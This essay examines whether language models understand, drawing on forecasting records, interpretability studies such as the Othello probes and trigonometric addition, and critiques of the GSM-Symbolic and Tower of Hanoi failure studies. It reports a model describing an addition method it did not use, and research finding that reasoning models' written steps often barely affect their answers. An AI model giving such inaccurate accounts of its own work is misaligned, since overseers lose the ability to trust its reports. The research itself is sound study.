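The hard core of the sceptics' programme is the claim that language models don't understand, and the protective belt includes their views about which tasks require understanding. When a model does one of these tasks and the sceptic responds only by dropping it from the list of such tasks, the revision is degenerating. The optimists' hard core is the claim that further development of these models will produce general intelligence, and their belt includes their predicted dates for this.

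### Marcus on the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus also revised his view about mathematics. In December 2024, the day after OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3, he suggested in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that such a model might work on problems for which developers can generate huge amounts of practice material, but not on others. He wrote that he had seen "zero evidence that o3 could work reliably in open-ended domains".

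In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed Alpöge's guidance and the use of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He added that methods that rely on checking had helped more with mathematics than with other subjects, exactly as he had predicted in 2024.

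His 2024 essay already divides problems in roughly this way, so he didn't invent the distinction to explain the proof. The distinction also implied where to expect progress and where not to, which the complaint about trophies never did. So the revision passes the first part of Lakatos's test, and the progress in mathematics is consistent with its passing the second.

But optimists expected the same thing. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Since both sides expected this result, it can't favour either. The distinction also doesn't depend on a lack of understanding. A developer that can check answers automatically can train a model on millions of attempts, which would help the model whether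 or not it understood mathematics.

The prediction is also only comparative. AI could help more with mathematics than with law and still become excellent at law. To support his hard core, Marcus needs to name work that is difficult to check and say what models will still get wrong in that work on a given date. He has partly done this in his bet with Brundage, which includes obituaries, legal briefs and screenplays.

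### Revisions by optimists

Optimists have also made many failed predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the 2025 forecasts it evaluated had overestimated progress, although it noted that people who make bold short-term forecasts tend to be optimists. In 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet against him, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions* rated Musk's forecast mostly false. In 2025, Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year, and "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." Changing the date without explaining why the old one was wrong is degenerating in the same way as changing the task.

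Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, in 2025. None did, but AI helped to solve one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, less than a year after the deadline. The forecast was wrong, but it was much closer to the truth than a prediction that no language model could ever contribute to such a proof. A fair record should therefore include how far each prediction missed by, and in which direction. AI Futures, the group behind the detailed scenario *AI 2027*, did something like this in February 2026, when it estimated that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

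Forecasters who expect fast progress have also underestimated it. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* explains that the author decided within months that this prediction had failed, but then found the case less clear. In 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not, within five years, produce number theory papers good enough for a leading journal for at most $100,000 each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

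### When moving the goalposts is fair

Sceptics are sometimes right to demand a new task after a model does the old one, though people accuse them of "moving the goalposts". A separate experiment showed that BERT had relied on words such as "not". Because this evidence was independent of the original score, it gave even people who had trusted the old test good reason to want a better one. A sceptic has no such reason if their only evidence of a shortcut is that the model passed.

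If Ruth said that lift puzzles require understanding and now thinks they don't, she was wrong about what understanding is needed for. Even if her move to a new test is fair, she should be less confident about that choice, and she should say what the next model will fail before it comes out. If she waits for the release and then looks for a mistake, she will almost certainly find one, as she would with any person she questioned for long enough. The prediction that every model will make some silly mistake is true of any imperfect system, whether or not it understands anything.

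The sceptic's best reply is that critics can always find new silly mistakes, and Marcus suggests a way to measure this. In 2025 he found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, and he says that this will be much harder with true general intelligence. Suppose critics agreed on a time limit and on what counts as a question that most people find easy, then searched each new model in the same way. If they kept finding about as many failures in an hour, Marcus's view that the general problem persists would gain support, even if each new model answered all the old examples correctly. If finding that many began to take days, the general problem would be shrinking.

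Jessica Taylor made a forecast of this kind in 2023. The task was to write 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She said she wouldn't be surprised if a model solved that exact prompt by 2025, but that it would probably still fail something similar that people find easy. This was a small version of Marcus's reply, made in advance. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked the forecast false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

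## The view that the test must look inside the model

Bets and forecasts about what a model will get wrong concern only its answers. But two systems can give the same answers in different ways, and Block thought intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. Suppose two models solve all of Ruth's lift puzzles. One keeps a record of who is in the lift and updates it whenever somebody gets in or out. The other relies on rules of thumb, such as leaving out any name that comes just before "gets out". More puzzles would tell them apart only if Ruth happened to write some on which the rules of thumb fail.

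*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a few general mechanisms or on "a swarm of shallow heuristics". The paper draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Block could only imagine opening his machine, but anyone who has a language model's weights can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again. On this view, a claim about understanding is a claim about these internal workings, so researchers should test it by examining them.

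### Probes and interventions

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Probes, like the ones Jin and Rinard trained, predict facts from these numbers. Ruth could collect activations from thousands of puzzles, label each set according to whether Ben was in the lift at that point, and train a probe to predict the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts that Ben was in the lift if the total, w·x + b, is above zero. If the probe predicts correctly on new puzzles, the activations contain information about where Ben is.

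The model may not use this information to produce its answer. A more powerful, nonlinear probe might also compute Ben's location itself from a list of who moved, a possibility that Jin and Rinard tried to rule out in their robot experiment. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar worry about climate models. A program designed to detect the jet stream could find it in a simulation's numbers, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams.

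A stronger test is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Beckmann and Queloz retell a story by the computer scientist Kenneth Li that explains why. Two friends play the board game Othello by a window, calling out their moves, and a crow that can't see the board starts calling out legal moves too. The friends find two kinds of seed on the crow's perch, laid out like the discs on their board. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the position the seeds now show. The original layout might have been a coincidence, but since the crow's call followed the change, it must be using the seeds to choose its moves.

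### A board inside an Othello model

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on a square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on such lists from 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they removed the training games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model wasn't simply recalling games.

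They then trained nonlinear probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. For the intervention, they altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed, and compared the model's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error whenever those choices included an illegal move or left out a legal one. Some of the altered boards could never arise in a legal game, so the model can't have learned how to respond to them from its training games.

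Linear probes had failed, so the nonlinear probes might have been computing the board state themselves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes succeed if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc relative to the player about to move. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The researchers could now flip or remove a disc in the model's representation just by pushing the activations in one direction.

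| Change to the internal board | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Disc flipped, possible position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Disc flipped, impossible position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc flipped by a push in one direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc removed by a push in one direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

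These results refute the claim that a network trained only to predict the next token can't form a model of the situation the tokens describe. The finding also extends beyond this network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models they had trained on the game.

But the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could sometimes find the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the board was complete. They suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Changing the internal board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods.

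### How models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with six to eight billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% right. The models represented each number a internally as a position along a line, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each T, the cosine and sine give the position of a hand that goes round a dial once every T numbers.

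To add 36 and 59, the model in effect starts with the hands on its dials at 36 and moves them forward by 59. On the dial that goes round every 10, the hand moves from 6 to 15, which is the same place as 5, so the answer ends in 5. The dial that goes round every 100 hardly distinguishes 95 from 94 or 96, but it puts the answer at about 95, and 95 is the only number near there that ends in 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving the model a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 59 instead of 36 + 59, and replacing its activations for 12 with the values their formula gave for 36. This raised the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59. On average, the formula's values raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual activations for the number and 3.09 for a formula without dials. The formula did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying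 by 1.5, so it may not fully describe how these models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival account, in which particular neurons apply separate rules of thumb.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic developed a way to trace which features inside a model lead to which others as it answers a question. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it arrived first at Texas and then at Austin. Its method for adding 36 and 59 was less orderly. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one mechanism estimated the sum at roughly 92, while others worked out that it ended in 95 and in 5.

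When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't what the researchers found Claude doing. Ruth therefore can't rely on a model's own account of how it solved a lift puzzle, though people aren't always good at describing how they do things either.

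### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but experiments reported in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* cast doubt on whether reading it can replace looking inside the model. In 2025, Kambhampati's group trained a model on incorrect or irrelevant working instead of correct working, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct working sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could take the place of readable working.

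Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley tested openly available reasoning models on mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps the models wrote had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, and removing half of the steps barely affected the scores. Kambhampati compares such text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the words hardly matter.

These experiments are also interventions, but on the text instead of the activations. They show that a model can give a right answer that doesn't depend on its written steps. The text still matters in some cases, because the remaining 40% to 70% of the steps did have some effect. Most people's written working also contains lines that they could cross out without changing the result. The dots may help by giving the model more computation before it has to answer, but that wouldn't tell us what it computes.

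The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the reasoning behind a mathematical proof, not the raw reasoning.

Until someone can check whether a model's written working affected its answer, neither side should rely much on that working. Good working is weak evidence that the model understood the problem. A critic who finds an absurd step also needs a reason to think the step affected the answer.

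### Planets without Newton

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and his laws also apply to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would come to rely on Newton's laws.

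They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points in orbits from our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger version of the test, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity that the network's answers implied. The program found a different law for each of five sets of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

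Vafa and colleagues didn't look inside the network. They reasoned that how a system generalises from a few examples shows what it has learned, and that when several structures can be read from a network, probes can't show which it uses. Their results are good evidence that this network didn't rely on Newton's laws. The strange formulas are weaker evidence of what it relied on instead, because a program that searches for a formula to fit bad answers will usually find one.

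They also retested Othello by taking networks that could already play and training them to report the whole board. The networks often reported a wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board, as if they had kept only "enough of" the board to choose a move. This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to, because a probe that is right about 99.6% of squares, with independent mistakes, still gets at least one of the 64 squares wrong on about 23% of boards.

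In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason for the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the actual coordinates, with random noise added during training, and varied how many past positions the networks could see.

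When a network was given 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the dimensions of the ellipse less well. All of these networks learned only to predict the next position, so training on prediction can't by itself explain why the original network didn't represent Newton's force.

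However, Liu and colleagues used probes without intervening, so they may have found force that the network does not use. A planet's acceleration, and so the force on it, is roughly proportional to r₃ − 2r₂ + r₁, where the r's are three successive positions. A network that holds two positions and a good prediction of the third therefore contains the force almost automatically.

### Beckmann and Queloz's signs of understanding

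Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they propose internal signs of it at three levels. At the lowest level, which they call conceptual understanding, the model has a single internal feature for something that people describe in many ways. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" in answer to a question about its physical form.

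At the next level, the model connects features to represent facts about the world and, in the best cases, updates that representation as the facts change. The main example is the Othello board. At the highest level, called principled understanding, a compact procedure replaces memorised cases. The example is a small network that learned to add numbers on a dial with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13.

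After about 10,000 passes through its training sums, this network began to get nearly all new sums right as well. Researchers found that it was now adding by rotation. At different points in training, they switched off the part that did this, and then everything except that part, which let them track how the procedure replaced memorised answers.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work at the same time and vary greatly in quality, so they don't conclude that models generally understand what they write. In one study, researchers found a mechanism that correctly judged whether an argument was valid, but other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements were could outweigh it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are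 better at overriding them and looking for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. If they are right, a model may understand what it writes in answer to one question but not in answer to another on the same subject.

### Which structure would count

These signs are useful as a test only if researchers say beforehand what they are looking for. The Othello researchers found no linear record of which discs were black and which were white, but others later found a linear record of which were "mine" and which were "yours". The new description also correctly predicted how pushing the model's internal state in a particular direction would change its moves, so a sceptic would have less reason to complain that the test was changed until the model passed. Without such a check, someone who tries enough descriptions and powerful enough probes will eventually find something that fits.

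The choice of structure can also decide the result. Vafa and colleagues said in advance that they were looking for Newton's laws, and their network failed. If the test had been for Kepler's ellipses instead, the network that Liu and colleagues trained with 100 positions at a time would have done well on the probes. Liu and colleagues give more credit to their network that was given only two positions at a time. They think a grasp of forces would let a system cope with situations unlike any it had seen, but this is speculation, and in their own tests the ellipse network made more accurate predictions. Whether understanding orbits requires forces depends partly on what we mean by understanding, which examining more networks won't settle.

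Some people would also require the structure to resemble the human one. This is hard to apply to addition, because nobody has traced how a person adds 36 and 59 in as much detail as Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition in their models. In practice, people tend to compare the model's method with the one taught in schools, and Claude's answer shows that it's possible to describe that method without using it internally.

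A model's method isn't defective just because it differs from the human one. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf regard it as a bias to assume that a model's method can't be general just because people use another. Researchers can test how general it is. For instance, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones, so it would be fair to doubt that its method for two-digit sums extends to longer ones, whether or not people use the same method.

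### "It's only predicting the next word"

Many people would say that none of this matters, because a language model only predicts the next word. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) says that prediction can explain understanding away only if it is the better explanation and the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.

People who hold this view doubt that a mechanical explanation of a model's output competes with one based on understanding. Most people accept that someone's decision to take the stairs can be explained both by their neurons and by what they wanted. The training objective also rules out little about what a model can learn. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, so a network may have to learn some arithmetic to get better at prediction. *Understanding Large Language Models* makes a similar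 point about evolution, which favoured whatever helped animals survive and reproduce but produced complicated behaviour such as forming social bonds.

Prediction also isn't a very informative explanation, because it applies equally well to the multiplication problems that GPT-4 got right and the ones it got wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to explaining everything people do as matter in motion. The claim that a model relies on superficial patterns is more informative, because it implies that the model's score will fall when someone changes the details of a problem. But that claim is about which method the model learned, and training on prediction could produce a model that relies on such patterns or one that doesn't.

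The argument works better for consciousness. A model trained on a great deal of writing about feelings would describe feelings whether or not it had any, so its descriptions are poor evidence that it has them. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that the explanations plausibly compete in this case. For other abilities, a critic could make the argument more informative and testable by saying where prediction should fail, such as on problems whose right answer is a very unusual string of words.

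Another version of the argument is that a model trained on text has the wrong kind of history to understand, because nobody was sharing thoughts with it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what people think and want, especially when developers train it on people's preferences. They are right that a model's history alone can't rule this out, but showing that a model has learned to do this would take evidence from inside it.

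### An internal claim that could be false

To be falsifiable, a claim about a model's insides should name a structure, a change to that structure and the effect the change should have on the output. Ruth might claim that a model keeps a record of who is in the lift. She trains a probe to find the record in one set of puzzles. In a new puzzle, Ben gets out at the second floor, and right after that sentence she changes the record to show him still in the lift. If her claim is true, the model should now include Ben among the people in the lift at the fifth floor, and should count one more person if asked how many there are. Its answers about anything else should stay the same, and random changes of the same size shouldn't have this effect.

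Ruth also has to say where she will make the change. Li and colleagues had to alter several layers in a row, because when they altered only one, the next layer partly undid the change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that a network may build up such a record gradually over several layers while using it. So if Ruth changes one layer and nothing happens, the record may still be there.

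For the same reason, it is harder to show that a model has no such record. The first Othello probes failed because they were trained to classify pieces as black or white, while the model recorded them as the current player's or the opponent's. A sceptic can make a stronger case by specifying in advance which kinds of record would count and which layers to search, and then accepting the result. Both sides would need access to the model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their best systems.

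Researchers who have access to the model's internals can test whether it fails because it doesn't understand lifts, as Ruth originally claimed. Suppose understanding here means having a correct record of who is in the lift. For each puzzle the model gets wrong, Ruth can put the correct record into its activations and change nothing else. If most of the answers become right, she has good evidence that the missing record caused the failures. If the record was already correct and in use when the model gave its wrong answers, the model failed for some other reason.

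## What a model's failure shows

Ruth needs a model's weights to put a correct record of the passengers into it. Most people who say a model failed because it doesn't understand have seen only its answers, so they have to rule out other causes without examining its internals.

### Fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that when a machine makes a mistake no person would make, it may lack the competence, or the test may have put it under constraints that people don't face. One of his examples was image-labeling software that sometimes gives a confident label to meaningless static. People can answer "static", but the software has to pick from a fixed list. In an earlier experiment by Firestone and a colleague, people who also had to pick from given labels chose the software's label much more often than chance.

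In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf say it is biased to treat a model's failure as proof of incompetence without checking for other causes. They expect critics to object that human thought is the only proper standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human writing. They reply that researchers have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for, and can then revise their description of an ability based on what they find in the models.

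This is reasonable, but an enthusiast could keep changing the description until the model fits it. Each new description should therefore lead to a new prediction, as Ruth's story about leaked answers did.

Millière and Rathkopf also compare this bias to what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of defining an ability by the human case and then exaggerating how good people are at it. It is easy to exaggerate how well people would do on a test that nobody has given them.

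### Rival causes

At least five other things can make a model fail one of Ruth's puzzles even if it understands lifts.

| Rival cause | How it could spoil a lift puzzle | What Ruth could change |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | "Ben steps aside for Dee" may or may not mean that he leaves the lift | Give the puzzle to people, then reword it |
| Output limit | The program cuts the answer off before the last name | Allow a longer answer |
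| Tokens | Ruth asks how many letters the passengers' names contain, but the model receives whole words or parts of words | Put spaces between the letters |
| Missing side skill | Ruth asks for the passengers' total weight, and the model adds it up wrongly | Supply a calculator |
| Lack of effort | The model answers a thirty-floor puzzle without working through it | Ask for full working, or choose a higher reasoning setting |

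If the score rises after one of these changes, the cause that change addresses was responsible for at least some of the failures. This holds only if the change doesn't give away the answer. Adding a reminder to the prompt that Ben got out at the second floor would raise the score whatever the cause was.

### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, makes one of the best-known cases for blaming failures on a lack of understanding. The researchers turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In a further test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but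 five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The extra clause lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models "convert statements to operations without truly understanding their meaning". They also gave Llama 3 8B eight solved problems, each with a clause to ignore, and it did no better.

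A rival explanation is that the questions were unclear. Nearly every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so a reader may suspect that the questioner meant the small kiwis to be excluded. Another item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Both OpenAI reasoning models left out the donated items, which is a defensible reading. But some items are clear. One asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and gave $261.90, which no sensible reading of the question supports.

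*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the rival explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was irrelevant. For instance, it accepted a bulk discount for buying 50 or more items when the customer was buying fewer, but rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed" and counted as two-pointers. On the full set, scores fell almost exactly as they had in the original study. On the 117 questions that GPT-5.5 accepted, they fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no fall.

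GPT-4o's drop disappeared in the rerun because of the choice of questions. Progress since 2024 can't explain it, because the rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that Apple's findings were valid for the models of 2024 and are now out of date, but its own result casts doubt on whether the finding about GPT-4o was valid even then.

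It has weaknesses too. A model wrote the clauses, and they may be easier to ignore than Apple's. Only 12% of them passed the audit. With 117 questions, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about four points, so a small drop could go unnoticed, though a 30-point drop could not. Claude Opus, the second auditor, accepted 36% of the clauses, and its agreement with the first auditor was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection.

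A more serious worry is that the auditors were themselves language models. If language models tend to treat every number as important, an auditor with that tendency will call the most misleading clauses ambiguous and remove the questions that would have revealed it. Giving the rejected questions to people could settle this. If people also subtract the small kiwis, the questions are unclear. If they almost never do, the models have a problem that people don't. Neither study reports giving its questions to people.

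Irrelevant text still makes models less accurate in other tests. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models become less accurate, and write more reasoning, as the distracting text gets more similar to the question. Longer distracting text didn't make them write more reasoning, which suggests that they mistake similar text for useful information. So the rerun shows only that clearly irrelevant clauses in school arithmetic hardly affect these three models.

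### Different models, different causes

Scores also fell in the part of Apple's study that changed only names and numbers, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying steps from their training data instead of reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated this part with 20 of the original models. Fifty versions of a question made from one template are not independent, so the paper used a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models then had a statistically significant drop. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and after accounting for this, four of those eight drops were no longer significant. Apple's researchers had already acknowledged that their results would not be significant under other statistical assumptions, but they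 didn't think extensive testing of this kind added much.

Długosz and colleagues then changed how the eight models had to answer. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a short program for a computer to run, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Another, gemma-2b, recovered when the worked examples first listed every quantity under a heading, which suggests that it had been mixing up what each number referred to. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer at all in the new formats. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns copied from training data.

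They call these explanations hypotheses, and they tested no model that had more than 30 billion weights or was released after Apple's study. A drop that isn't statistically significant may also be real. But if the explanations are roughly right, the claim that language models fail these problems because they don't understand them is false for several of the models that failed, and a critic has to make the causal claim about one model at a time.

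### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size could be adjusted. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and beyond a certain size all of them scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

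Alex Lawsen wrote most of a reply with Claude Opus, and it spread quickly online. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he meant it as "obvious satire", but some of its points were sound. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that Apple had included river-crossing puzzles with no solution. In the river-crossing puzzles, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat with k seats only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Three seats are therefore enough for five pairs but not for six, and Apple had marked models wrong for failing to get six or more across. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles, but added that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only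 11 moves.

Lawsen also blamed output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed are enough for 12 discs. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well below 12 discs, and suggested that they had stopped before reaching the limit. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. This rules out an output limit as the main cause.

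Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues fairly objected that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who gets an integral from software hasn't shown they understand integration. They also cited the Chinese room to show that someone can use tools without understanding. But the man in Searle's room makes no mistakes, so the example can't link mistakes to a lack of understanding.

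### Small errors over many moves

A model may also fail because small errors accumulate, which can make a steady error rate look like a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve about 73% of five-disc puzzles, 28% of seven-disc ones, 8% of eight-disc ones and almost none with ten discs.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a more detailed version of this idea. Models had to give the first c moves for ten discs, and the researchers labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell as c grew, along the curve the theory predicted. The researchers took this as evidence that the models reasoned soundly but accumulated small random errors.

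The simplest form of this explanation, in which every move carries the same risk of error, doesn't fit all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the risk were constant, the number of discs shouldn't affect where the first error comes. The risk per move may rise with the size of the puzzle, or the model may put less effort into larger puzzles, which would also explain why it wrote less reasoning for them. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek-R1, always pick the most probable token. It did slightly worse, so the randomness didn't cause the failures.

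Shojaee and colleagues' most useful test of the causal claim was to put the solution method in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size, and the same happened with a less familiar puzzle about swapping checkers. The researchers took this as a further sign of weak reasoning, because following a method should be easier than finding one. But the result also counts against one version of the claim that models fail because they don't understand. If understanding the puzzle means knowing how to solve it, then lack of understanding didn't cause the failures, because they continued when the prompt supplied the method. A critic can reply that understanding a method includes being able to carry it out over hundreds of moves, but that makes the explanation nearly circular, since failing to carry out the method would itself count as not understanding it.

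Newer models still fail on long puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reports a similar collapse in a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different problem whose depth the researchers could set. At a depth of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 6 out of 10. At a depth of 127, each got 3 out of 100. The models finished all their answers at the greater depths, so no output limit had cut them off. Letting a model use tools raised its accuracy from 1% to 88% in one condition.

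This supports a performance claim about very long tasks without tools, but it doesn't identify the cause. *LEAD* (2026) describes a set-up that could help, in which the model gets the solution method and the current position of the discs, makes one move, and then starts afresh from the new position. If a model nearly always moves correctly from a single position but fails to produce the whole list, it can choose the right move at each step but has trouble keeping track. Scores for people would also help. Someone writing out 255 moves by hand, with no discs to look at, might well make a mistake, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand the rules.

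### Letters in the wrong order

In the third dispute, researchers did have human scores. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem as well as people or better. In one kind, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to make the same change to i j k l. The answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. Webb and colleagues took these results as evidence that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

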